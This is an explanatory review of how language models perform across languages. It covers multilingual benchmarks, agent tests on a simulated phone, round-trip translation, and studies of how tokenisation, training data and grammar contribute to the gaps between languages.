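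A model can have an average this high and still do much worse in some languages. Suppose a test covers 40 languages, and a model scores 95% in 36 of them and 77% in the other four. Its average is (36 × 95 + 4 × 77) / 40 = 93.2%, the same as the Global MMLU figure.

Small differences between high scores also matter more than they appear to. A model that scores 97% in English and 90% in Hindi makes more than three times as many mistakes in Hindi. But as scores rise, faulty questions account for a larger share of the remaining errors, so a difference of a point or two may be due more to the exam than to the model.

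Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the model's output quality varies by language, and again reports results on Global MMLU and MILU. Some cards have no multilingual results. Caciolai and colleagues give OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking as an example.

### GreekMMLU: an exam written in Greek

Zhang and colleagues collected 21,805 multiple-choice questions in 45 subjects, from primary-school lessons to professional licensing exams. The topics include the Greek deities associated with arts and letters (the Muses), Greek driving rules, accounting and maritime rescue. They released 16,857 questions and kept the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. Greek-speaking experts did a final check of 5% of the questions in each subject, estimated that about 2% were faulty, and corrected the ones they found.

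The study tested more than 80 models. The table shows how eight of them scored on the public questions and on the subset about Greek history, literature, mythology, traditions and language.

| Model | All subjects | Greek-specific subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2 | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 79.7 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.7 | 86.9 |
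| EuroLLM 22B | 72.2 | 79.0 |
| Krikri 8B | 66.5 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.6 | 64.8 |
| Random guessing | 30.4 | 31.6 |

GreekMMLU has no English version, so it cannot measure how much worse models do in Greek than in English. But the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, misses only 6.8% of the questions, so it could score at most 6.8 points higher on an English exam of the same difficulty.

Most weaker models have far more room to improve, but much of that has little to do with Greek. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and no special adaptation to Greek, beats the 8-billion-parameter Greek model Krikri by 13 points. Adaptation clearly helps at the smaller size, where Krikri scores 6.9 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was adapted from, and 10 points higher on Greek-specific subjects. The larger gain on those subjects suggests that the extra training added factual knowledge as well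 as language skill.

Every model in Zhang and colleagues' table does better on the Greek-specific subjects than on the others, although the paper says the Greek-specific ones are harder for models. One likely reason is that many of the Greek-specific questions come from primary and secondary schools, and models generally do better on school questions than on university and professional ones.

The commercial models' lead is slightly uncertain because the researchers scored commercial models on the answer letter they wrote, but open-weight models on the option to which they gave the highest probability. This difference in scoring is unlikely to account for a 13-point lead.

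### Questions about India in English and Hindi

For IndicQuest v2, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted questions from Indian textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and then checked them. Three people reviewed the questions that passed and rejected another 20 to 25%. The remaining 3,471 questions have answers of one to five words, such as "Durand Cup" for the name of India's oldest football tournament. GPT-5.4 Mini translated the questions and answers separately into 19 Indian languages, so that it could not match answers to questions.

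Sarvam 30B, trained on text in Indian languages, and Google's Gemma 4 31B, a general model of similar size, gave opposite results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in five of the nine subjects and the overall average.

| Subject | Gemma, English | Gemma, Hindi | Sarvam, English | Sarvam, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 50.8 | 62.3 | 31.2 | 28.3 |
| Political science | 72.7 | 80.2 | 67.8 | 50.4 |
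| Sports | 38.1 | 43.6 | 34.1 | 24.9 |
| Science | 68.3 | 69.5 | 64.6 | 45.8 |
| Commerce | 75.2 | 69.9 | 67.3 | 58.8 |
| All nine subjects | 62.2 | 66.9 | 48.7 | 38.6 |

Gemma did better in Hindi in eight of nine subjects. Sarvam did worse in Hindi in all nine, even though its tokeniser cuts Hindi into unusually few pieces.

Hindi may have an advantage in this test that it would not have elsewhere, because Hindi textbooks and newspapers discuss Indian law and politics, and a model may have learned some facts from them. The Hindi wording of a question can also help. One question asks for the name of an umbrella-shaped astronomical device, and the answer, *chatra yantra*, means "umbrella instrument". A Hindi translation of the question may well contain both words of the answer.

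Grading could have contributed to Sarvam's drop. The judge, Gemma 3 12B, had instructions to reject any answer in a different language from the question, so a correct answer in English to a question in another language would get no credit. The grading method also has a large effect on scores. When Jain and colleagues accepted only answers that contained the exact expected phrase, Gemma 4's English score fell from 62.2% to 37.3%, though the models' ranking in English hardly changed.

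Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest English score, 86.9%, but it also wrote the questions.

The results for some of the other languages look unreliable. Gemma's Telugu score is between 0.7 and 0.9 points below its Assamese score in every subject, a far more regular gap than separate tests would normally produce. The Assamese score for commerce is 70.1%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 153 gives that percentage. The English and Hindi scores do not have these problems.

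### Agents working in eleven languages

OMNILINGUALGAIA2 is the most detailed of the recent tests. Caciolai and colleagues, who work at Meta, started from GAIA2, in which an agent works on a simulated phone containing an invented person's emails, contacts and calendar. They used 640 tasks, 160 of each of four kinds:

- Search tasks ask the agent to find information on the phone.
- Execution tasks ask it to carry out instructions that take several steps.
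- Adaptability tasks require it to respond when something changes.
- Ambiguity tasks contain an unclear request, and the agent should ask what the user means before acting.

Gemma 4 31B translated the requests, the contents of the phone and the expected answers into ten languages. A shared list of terms kept names and titles consistent, because otherwise a request might mention an event by a title that doesn't appear in the translated calendar.

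A program grades each attempt by comparing the agent's actions with the required ones, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges any free text. To check that this judge works in other languages, the researchers had it grade translations of 153 attempts that people had already graded in English. They measured its agreement with the human grades using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.97 in English and Chinese, 0.96 in Japanese and 0.90 in Hindi. It was lowest, at 0.89, in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet, so the judge was not noticeably worse in non-Latin scripts.

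The next table shows the scores averaged over the four kinds of task. An agent solves a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Language | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi 2.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 82.7 | 68.4 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 62.2 |
| Spanish | 79.4 | 60.3 | 54.4 | 58.4 | 55.3 |
| Indonesian | 76.0 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 52.8 | 51.6 |
| Portuguese | 75.2 | 60.9 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 51.6 |
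| Turkish | 74.9 | 59.9 | 51.2 | 54.5 | 50.2 |
| French | 74.5 | 60.1 | 53.6 | 55.9 | 53.6 |
| German | 71.4 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 53.6 | 51.3 |
| Italian | 71.4 | 60.8 | 54.1 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| Hindi | 72.6 | 55.9 | 50.1 | 51.9 | 41.3 |
| Chinese | 71.4 | 54.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 | 50.8 |
| Japanese | 69.5 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 51.7 | 41.9 |

Every agent did best in English. Japanese had the lowest score for four of the five, and Hindi for the fifth. Low scores are surprising for Japanese and even more so for Chinese, because both have plenty of training text. The gap between scripts is much clearer in some agents than in others. GPT-5.4 scored about 60 in all seven Latin-script languages and between 51 and 56 in the other three. Claude did slightly better in Hindi than in German or Italian, and equally well in Chinese. With 640 tasks per language, a difference of two or three points may be due to chance.

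Claude scored an average of 9.1 points lower than in English when one success in three attempts counted as solving a task, 14.0 points lower on a single attempt, and 17.5 points lower when all three attempts had to succeed. The first measure hides how much less reliable Claude was outside English. Someone who asks once, in Hindi or French, would experience the 14-point gap.

The results also leave out part of the effect of long token sequences. The researchers ran the open-weight agents with a context limit of 131,000 tokens, and up to 44% of runs in Hindi, 34% in Japanese and 20% in Chinese broke off when they reached it. If an attempt failed only for this reason, the researchers scored it again with the longest context the model allows. A user whose software keeps the smaller limit could therefore see a larger gap than the table shows.

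### How much of the gap is the agent's own fault

Caciolai and colleagues examined Claude's failures to find out how many the model caused. They had a language model compare each failed attempt in a sample with a successful English attempt at the same task, and attribute the failure to the translation, the grader or the agent. Five linguists then reviewed 140 of these decisions and agreed with 128.

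When Claude never solved a task in a language, translation was the cause 59% of the time. When it succeeded in only some attempts, translation was the cause 12% of the time and Claude's own mistakes 75%. This difference is expected because a bad translation spoils every attempt. After weighting the two groups by number of failures, the researchers attributed 55% of the gap to Claude's own mistakes, 35% to translation and 10% to the grader. By that estimate, Claude's mistakes account for about 8 of the 14 points it loses on a single attempt.

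Translation caused a larger share of the failures in Hindi (48%) and Chinese (45%) than in Japanese (30%), Spanish (24%) or Turkish (16%). Each figure is based on about 15 tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, Claude is probably better in Hindi and Chinese than its scores indicate.

One request concerned events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as "job titles", so Claude looked for people's positions and found nothing.

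The other example asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US" from a phone with two American contacts. In English, "contact" is singular, so Claude noticed the conflict and asked which one the user meant. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian need not mark the plural, so the translated request could refer to both contacts, and Claude deleted both in every attempt. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so the cause was grammar rather than script.

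Agents also used their tools differently in other languages. GPT-5.4 used them 21.6% more often than in English, and 41% more often in Hindi. Claude used them 7.6% less often on average, and cut back most on the tasks where it lost accuracy. The researchers interpret this as giving up early. All three agents they examined spent more of their effort looking things up and less making changes.

### Names in two scripts

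To find out why Chinese, Hindi and Japanese had the lowest scores, Caciolai and colleagues examined Claude's failures in 939 tasks in these languages. In 88 of them, or 9%, the failure involved the script. Usually the agent searched for a name in one form while the tool required another. Suppose a request mentions 田中 and the contact list has the same surname as "Tanaka". A search for 田中 finds nothing, and an agent that stops there fails the task.

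Often the agent mentioned both forms of the name in its reasoning but searched for only one. It had therefore recognized the name, and a second search would have solved the problem. In 53 of the 88 cases, the phone's data used the two scripts inconsistently, which made the task harder. The researchers attribute the other 35 entirely to the agent.

They estimate that this carelessness with names lowers Claude's score in the three languages by about two points, or about half of the gap to Latin-script languages such as Spanish and Indonesian. Claude averaged 71.2 in the three languages and 74.7 in all seven Latin-script languages, so two points is a little over half of that 3.5-point gap. But Spanish and Indonesian alone average 77.7, and carelessness with names would explain less than a third of that 6.5-point gap.

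An appreciable part of Claude's gap between scripts comes from how it uses tools. Developers could reduce the gap by making search tools accept several spellings, or by training agents to try another form when a search finds nothing. This estimate covers only Claude, which has a smaller gap between scripts than most of the other agents.

### Larger models and more reasoning

Caciolai and colleagues also compared four sizes of Qwen 3.5, counting single attempts.

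| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, 3B active | 17.8 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 122B, 10B active | 19.7 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| 27B, all active | 27.5 | 17.1 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| 397B, 17B active | 31.6 | 18.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

"Active" parameters are the ones the model uses for each token. From the first row to the last, the gap between English and the other languages grew from about 8 points to nearly 13, and the researchers conclude that larger models do not close it. As a share of the English score, however, Hindi rose from 17% to 29%, and the ten-language average rose from 54% to 60%. The larger model still completes fewer than one Hindi task in ten.

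Raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lower of two settings to the higher narrowed its average gap in Italian, Japanese and Turkish from 9.2 points to 7.8. At the higher setting, the gap in Japanese execution tasks was still 18.9 points.

Anthropic has since released stronger models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports gains over Opus 5 in agent tasks. Even if scores rise in every language, the gap between languages can persist, as the Qwen results show.

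### What translating there and back reveals

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that popular multilingual exams mostly measure mathematics and factual knowledge. They compared exam scores with ratings from LMArena, a site where users choose the better of two answers, for three open-weight models (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B), each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the six models rank in the same order on both measures. MT-AIME24 consists of competition mathematics problems translated from English. AIME25 is an English mathematics test, and MMLU-Pro is an English test of general knowledge.

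| Multilingual test | Correlation with user ratings | Correlation with a similar English test |
|---|---|---|
| MT-AIME24 | −0.09 | 0.94 (AIME25) |
| INCLUDE | −0.26 | 0.83 (MMLU-Pro) |
| Round-trip translation | 0.94 | – |

In round-trip translation, a model translates an English text into another language and then back. A judge model compares the two English texts and deducts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, from a maximum of 100. A text needs at least 80 points to pass, so a single critical error fails it. The method needs no reference translation, and the judge model only needs to process English.

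With six models, a correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap between neighbours. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders agree at least this closely, so the probability of such agreement by chance is 0.8%. This agreement is good evidence that round trips measure something users care about, but six versions of three models are a small sample. The ratings also covered only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish, all of which have plenty of training text.

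The researchers then examined one Qwen3 model's mistakes in 11 languages. In Thai, French and Russian, every error on the mathematics test came from faulty reasoning, not from misunderstanding the question. On INCLUDE, more than 96% of the errors in Bengali and Chinese were factual. The models also did nearly all their reasoning in English, whatever the language of the question.

This weakens the case for using such exams to decide which of two models is better in Thai, but they can still be useful for measuring one model's gap between languages. If a model solves a problem in English and fails it in Thai, the difference must come from the language, the translation or chance, since the mathematics is the same.

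A factual error can also be a language problem, since a model may state a fact correctly when asked in English but not when asked in Hindi. Counting such an error as missing knowledge would hide the performance gap between the two languages. Caciolai and colleagues cite Bandarkar and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models have difficulty transferring knowledge from one script to another.

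Round-trip translation also misses some errors. A Thai translation with the wrong level of politeness may come back as good English, because English does not mark the difference. Skorobogat and colleagues tested idioms, ambiguous words and changes of tone separately and found that models ranked in nearly the same order as before. This supports the ranking, but nobody read the intermediate Thai or Japanese, so errors that disappear in the translation back to English remain undetected.

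### English, script and the amount of text

A single figure for the multilingual gap combines three differences: between English and other languages, between Latin and other scripts, and between languages with much and little training text. The OMNILINGUALGAIA2 scores can separate the first two. The table compares the seven Latin-script languages, as a group, with English and with the average of Chinese, Hindi and Japanese.

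| Agent | English | Latin script | Other scripts | English minus Latin | Latin minus other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 53.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 54.3 | 50.9 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 11.4 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 43.7 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 52.6 | 44.7 | 9.6 | 7.9 |
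| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 40.4 | 32.9 | 16.2 | 7.5 |

For six of the seven agents, performance drops more from English to other Latin-script languages than from those languages to ones in other scripts. Claude's performance, for example, drops more from English to French than from French to Hindi. Part of the first drop is artificial, because the tasks were translated into every language except English. But the researchers' analysis of Claude suggests that most of the total gap remains after removing translation and grading errors.

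The gap between scripts varies much more, from 3.0 points for Kimi to 11.0 for Gemma. The gap is real in this test, but three languages cannot represent all non-Latin scripts. Greek may not fit the pattern, since models scored about the same in Greek as in Czech and Finnish in the dialogue games.

All eleven languages in OMNILINGUALGAIA2 have a fair amount of text online, so the test cannot show what happens when text is scarce. Skorobogat and colleagues' main benchmark, Lost in Translation, does cover that case. It translates 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back to English. The table shows the percentage of texts that passed.

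| Chain | Scripts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | All Latin | 98.0 | 90.5 | 92.0 |
| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | One Latin | 98.0 | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | None Latin | 95.0 | 90.5 | 91.0 |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | None Latin | 95.5 | 90.0 | 77.0 |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | Two Latin | 93.0 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
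| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | All Latin | 95.5 | 61.5 | 87.0 |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | Two Latin | 78.5 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | All Latin | 40.0 | 4.0 | 15.0 |

The chain with by far the worst results is written entirely in the Latin alphabet. It includes Portuguese and Spanish, which these models handle well, so the losses must come mainly from Quechua and Guarani, two indigenous South American languages with little text online. Gemini passed 95.5% of texts through a chain of four Indian languages in four different scripts, but only 40.0% through this one. A shortage of text can therefore lower performance far more than an unfamiliar script.

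Gemma passed 90.0% of texts in the Indian chain but only 61.5% in the Nordic and Baltic chain, which is all Latin, and this is another reason not to judge by script. Each chain yields a single score, and a mistake in the first language carries over into the next three, so the results don't show which language caused the loss. Because mistakes carry over, the scores for the chains with Greek and Thai set a rough lower limit for those languages. Gemini passed 98.0% of texts in the chain with Greek and 93.0% in the chain with Thai, so neither language could have often destroyed the texts' meaning.

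## How much of the gap tokenisation explains

A model could do worse in Hindi or Thai than in English for at least four reasons. The tokeniser may cut words into pieces that are hard to learn from, or the model may have been trained on too little good text. The grammar may be harder to predict, or the test may be flawed. Researchers can test each explanation by checking a prediction that follows from it.

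| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Of two models trained on the same Hindi text, the one whose tokeniser cuts words more finely does worse |
| Training data | Two languages score alike once the model has read equal amounts of equally good text in both |
| Grammar | Languages with long, many-part words still score lower when text and token counts are equal |
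| Measurement | The gap shrinks or changes direction with a different score, translation or grader |

The causes are hard to separate because they usually occur together. A language with little text online gets few entries in the tokeniser's vocabulary, and long words take more tokens in any script. Tokenisation can also reduce the amount of text a model is trained on, because a training budget set in tokens covers less text when each word takes more tokens.

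### Scores that change with the unit

Much of the evidence comes from how well models predict text, which is usually scored by perplexity. For each token, the model's loss is −ln of the probability it gave to that token before seeing it, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so a lower perplexity means better prediction.

Suppose a model finds an English sentence and its Thai translation equally predictable, with a total of 60 nats each.

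| | English | Thai |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the sentence | 60 nats | 60 nats |
| Tokens | 20 | 60 |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 2.7 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 80 | 200 |
| Bits per byte | 1.08 | 0.43 |

Both perplexity and bits per byte make Thai look much easier, only because the same total is divided among more units.

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured how much text length distorts comparisons between languages. It used 50 small models, each trained on one language, covering ten languages and five vocabulary sizes. The training texts were translations of the same content, with about 20 million words per language. The rank correlation between perplexity and the number of tokens was −0.93, and the correlation between bits per byte and the number of bytes was −0.94. These scores therefore ranked the languages largely by the length of their text.

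For parallel sentences, the paper recommends using the undivided total (the first row of the table above). This total had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, bytes or characters. Its correlation with the number of characters was −0.38, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with ten languages but could reflect a real dependence.

The divided scores can be misleading, as they were for the multilingual model BLOOM. Of Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian, BLOOM had the best perplexity in Russian, although its training text contained hardly any. Its tokeniser cut Russian into many small pieces, which are easier to predict. Chinese had the worst bits per byte, although it had the second-largest share of the training text. Only the undivided total ranked the four languages by their share of that text. *Apples to Apples?* treats this as a sign that the total is a good measure,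 but the check assumes that more text leads to better prediction, so it can't also count as evidence that the amount of training text explains the gap.

The total is only valid if the translations contain the same information, and rankings based on it were unstable with fewer than about 500 sentences. By this measure, models trained on matching English and German text still predicted English sentences better than either of two independent German translations. The amount of text cannot explain this difference, which could come from grammar or from comparing original sentences with translated ones.

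Within one language, bits per byte, unlike perplexity, is still a fair way to compare models with different tokenisers. Regmi and colleagues used it to compare their matched Nepali models.

### Arnett and Bergen's three causes

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2025) tests explanations for a gap in model performance between languages with two types of grammar. Fusional languages, such as Greek, often pack several meanings into one ending. Agglutinative languages, such as Turkish and Japanese, tend to use a separate piece for each meaning, so their words can be very long.

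Arnett and Bergen first confirmed that language models do worse in agglutinative languages. They compared 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages. The models for each language came in up to three sizes and were trained on up to four amounts of data, from one million to one billion tokens. Perplexity was worse for the agglutinative languages, even after accounting for language family. Multilingual models such as BLOOM and Llama 2 also did worse in agglutinative languages on ordinary tests, after accounting for each language's share of the training data. Arnett and Bergen then examined three possible causes.

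Models might do worse in agglutinative languages because tokenisers split words into their meaningful parts less accurately. MorphScore measures this accuracy in 22 languages. It gives a word 1 point if a token ends at a chosen boundary between the word's parts and 0 if none does, and it leaves out words that stay whole. For example, the Greek name Αδριανής consists of Αδριανή and the ending ς, so splitting it into Α, δ and ριανής scores 0, while Α, δρ, ιανή and ς scores 1. Agglutinative languages averaged 66.3% and fusional ones 53.3%, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The score also had no significant relation to perplexity.

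Agglutinative languages needed 3.5% more tokens for the same FLORES-200 text, but the number of tokens did not predict perplexity. Rényi entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the tokens in the vocabulary, accounted for 3% of the variation in perplexity, compared with 10% for the type of grammar.

Some languages need more bytes than others for the same content, so files of equal size can contain unequal amounts of text. The Goldfish models, another collection trained on one language each, adjust for this by giving a language that needs three times as many bytes as English three times as many bytes of training text. Among Goldfish models for 154 languages, perplexity averaged 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6 for fusional ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Arnett and Bergen conclude that most of the gap came from unequal amounts of data and that tokenisation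 explains at most a small part.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Perplexity remained 8% higher in agglutinative languages, and a difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real. The Goldfish developers also scaled the text used to train the tokenisers, so data and tokenisation changed together. The first set of models were all trained on the same number of tokens. Agglutinative languages needed only 3.5% more tokens for the same content, so on average their models were trained on about 3.5% less content, which seems too small a shortage to explain the gap.

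Perplexity is also a problem because splitting a text into more tokens automatically lowers it. If fragmentation also makes text harder to predict, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no correlation between token counts and perplexity. Even a small difference in token count has a large effect. If agglutinative languages also needed 3.5% more tokens with the Goldfish tokenisers, dividing their total log loss by the fusional token count would raise their perplexity from 143.6 to about 171.

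The study also compares types of grammar, not scripts. It bears on scripts mainly through the extra bytes that many of them need.

In their review, Shani and colleagues similarly conclude that gaps often shrink once researchers equalise how words are split, how characters are encoded and how much text the model is trained on. In early studies, models did worse in languages with many word forms, but in later ones much of the difference disappeared when the tokeniser split words between meaningful parts or when the models had comparable amounts of text. They also attribute gaps to interference, which occurs when very different languages have to share the parameters of a model too small for all of them.

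The review makes a good argument against the idea that some languages are inherently too hard for models. It is less helpful for estimating how much each cause contributes, because it counts tokenisation, encoding and data together as design choices. It also relies partly on Arnett and Bergen's results, so it is not independent of them as evidence. *Apples to Apples?* criticises the review's recommendation to compare languages by character or byte.

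### Changing only the tokeniser

The most direct test is to train models that differ only in their tokeniser. *How Good Is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2021) did an early version of this, replacing multilingual tokenisers with ones made for a single language, and found that a dedicated tokeniser mattered about as much as the amount of training text. The models were BERT-style, and their multilingual tokenisers had few tokens for languages such as Greek, so there was much more to gain from replacing them than from replacing the best current tokenisers.

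In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 text-generating models, each with a different existing tokeniser, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. The models had the same architecture, with about a billion parameters each outside the token table. Tokens that appeared in several vocabularies started with the same vector in each model. The models trained on the same mixture of text, with 100 billion tokens, of which 40 billion were English and 15 billion each were Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish.

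Because the training budget was set in tokens, the models were trained on different amounts of text. The model that reads single bytes was trained on about 100 gigabytes, and the one with Gemma 2's tokeniser on about 471. Altıntaş and colleagues treat the extra text as a real advantage of compact tokenisers. They also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount of text affected accuracy on ordinary questions but did not explain how well the models handled altered ones.

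Their test mainly used altered questions. Native speakers translated 40 easy questions from English and then changed them as users might, for example with typing errors, the optional vowel marks of Farsi or missing accents. The score is the share of its original accuracy that a model loses, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as a loss of 25%. "Noise" in the table includes typing errors, misplaced spaces and lookalike characters.

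| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Loss from accents and vowel marks | Loss from noise, other languages | Average loss, all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 33% | 18% | 17% |
| ByT5 (single bytes) | 259 | 44% | 18% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 51% | 19% | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,256 | 55% | 24% | 26% |
| Gemma 2 | 256,128 | 42% | 25% | 26% |

TokenMonster had the smallest average loss of accuracy, although its developers built its vocabulary from English alone. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that cutting a word the same way wherever it appears helps. However, the TokenMonster model was less accurate on the unaltered questions. Tokens per word and vocabulary size did not explain the differences between tokenisers. Noise reduced the models' accuracy by 21% on average in the other four languages and by 15% in English.

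Increasing model size helped only a little. Three models that used Llama 3.2's tokeniser and had 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had average losses of 26%, 26% and 22% respectively.

These results show that the choice of tokeniser affects how a model copes with unusual spelling. They don't measure how much of the ordinary gap between languages it causes, because the researchers chose questions that most of the models already answered correctly, in five languages with plenty of training text. Altıntaş and colleagues cite another controlled study, by Ali and colleagues (2024), in which tokenisers designed mainly for English made multilingual models perform much worse across five European languages. A tokeniser that suits a language badly enough can therefore do serious harm, even if the language has plenty of text online.

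### Cutting the same text differently

Researchers can also change how a trained model's input is split into tokens without changing the model. Most text can be split into valid tokens in many ways. The word "time", for example, could be one token, two (ti + me) or four (one per letter). A tokeniser normally picks one standard split for each text, and the model trains almost entirely on these standard splits.

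*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) evaluated three models on six tests in 27 languages, with the same questions split into tokens either at random points or character by character. The table shows how much of their accuracy the models lost on average.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
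| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Languages that the standard tokeniser already cuts into more pieces lost more performance, while English was relatively stable. On one test, most of the loss remained when the researchers used only random cuts that kept the number of tokens within 5% of the standard count, so longer input was not the main reason. They also tested whether the models' sentence vectors could match translations. Thai was the most sensitive language across the models, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean generally lost less.

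The experiment measures how much a model's performance drops when text is split into tokens in an unfamiliar way. In ordinary use, a Thai sentence is always split the standard way, which the model has seen in training, so the result does not prove that fragmentation harms a language. The drop may be larger for a language with little training text simply because the model has learned it less well. Ghosh and Jyothi say that they do not separate the effect of fragmentation from the effects of the amount of text or vocabulary size.

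The main results also exclude the most fragmented languages. Qwen3's tokeniser already splits Nepali, Marathi, Tamil and six other languages almost into single characters, so there were hardly any other ways to split them to test.

The researchers then tried to make Qwen3 less dependent on the standard cut by training it on English science questions, each cut in 30 ways. Its average accuracy across languages rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with standard cuts and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones. But training it on 30 identical copies with the standard cut also raised the first figure to 81.2%, so most of the improvement came from practice on the questions. The model was also just as dependent on the standard cut as before, since the share of accuracy it lost to random cuts was 8.5% before the training on varied cuts and 8.6% after it.

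### One text in two spellings

Some languages have more than one spelling system, so researchers can change the token count while keeping the language the same. In *The Script Tax*, Dixit and Dixit (2026) tested multilingual BERT and XLM-R on the same text in two spellings. The models needed 2.10 to 2.35 tokens per word for the first spelling and 6.73 to 6.85 for the second. The paper reports a ratio of about 3.4, but these figures give at most 3.3. With the second spelling, the models also ran 16.5 times more slowly and predicted the text less well.

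| Bits per character | First spelling | Second spelling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 8.06 | 9.65 | 19.7% |
| XLM-R | 12.19 | 17.94 | 47.1% |

Dixit and Dixit attribute the difference to tokenisation, but the model's unfamiliarity with the spelling explains it at least as well. A tokeniser usually cuts a spelling into seven pieces per word because that spelling was rare in the tokeniser's training text, and it was probably rare in the model's too. The model would then predict it badly even if every word were a single token. Separating the two causes requires a model that has learned both spellings, or at least was trained on romanised text from the start.

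Another reason for caution is that the paper does not name the language or the spelling systems, or give the number of sentences. When the researchers converted the text to the other spelling and back, the result differed from the original by about 31 edits per 100 characters. They consider this evidence that conversion errors were not the main cause. Some of these errors may have arisen on the way back, but there are so many that it is hard to be confident the two versions had identical content.

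Bits per character also favours whichever spelling uses more letters, and the scores are suspiciously high. Guessing at random among 1,000 characters would score about 10 bits per character, and XLM-R did worse than that even with the easier spelling. Either the models could hardly predict the text, or something was wrong with the calculation. The study is reasonable evidence that an unusual spelling can take many more tokens, but it provides very little evidence of how much harm those extra tokens do.

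### A low token count in a weak model

Nepali speakers often type their language in Latin letters. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), Pant, Newpane and colleagues trained three small models on 9,000 instructions and answers that a program had converted from Devanagari. They trained each model three times and tested it on 1,000 new examples. "Overlap" in the table is chrF++, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference answer.

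| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per word | 2.72 | 2.94 | 3.00 |
| Parameters outside the token table | 2.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Original training tokens | 2 trillion | Up to 9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Overlap | 29.0 | 30.5 | 30.6 |
| Bits per byte | 0.842 | 0.779 | 0.821 |

Gemma's tokeniser split words into the fewest tokens, but Gemma did worst on both measures. It is also the smallest of the three models and had the least original training, which could easily outweigh a 10% difference in tokens. Pant and colleagues therefore call the result a counterexample to choosing a model by its token count, and do not use it to estimate how much tokenisation affects performance.

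They also measured token counts, which undermine an earlier explanation. Rimal and Rimal, who had trained larger models on similar text, blamed Llama's difficulties on a tokeniser that split romanised Nepali into too many tokens, but had not counted the tokens. Llama's tokeniser used slightly fewer tokens per word than Qwen3-8B's, although Qwen3-8B had scored higher.

### What predicts scores across languages

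Other researchers compare many models and languages to find what correlates with high scores. In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) found that models scored higher on MMLU-ProX, a translated exam, in languages where their tokenisers kept more words whole. No tokeniser measure predicted scores on English tests. Within the Qwen2.5 family, whose models all share a tokeniser, scores also rose more with model size in languages where more words were kept whole (rank correlation 0.91).

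Since those models have the same tokeniser, the pattern could just as well come from differences in training text, and Chiu acknowledges that the data may explain part of the result. The measure also works badly for Thai and Japanese, because it treats any text between spaces as a word. Differences in training text could also explain the correlations between token counts and accuracy in ALEE, the test of sentence embeddings.

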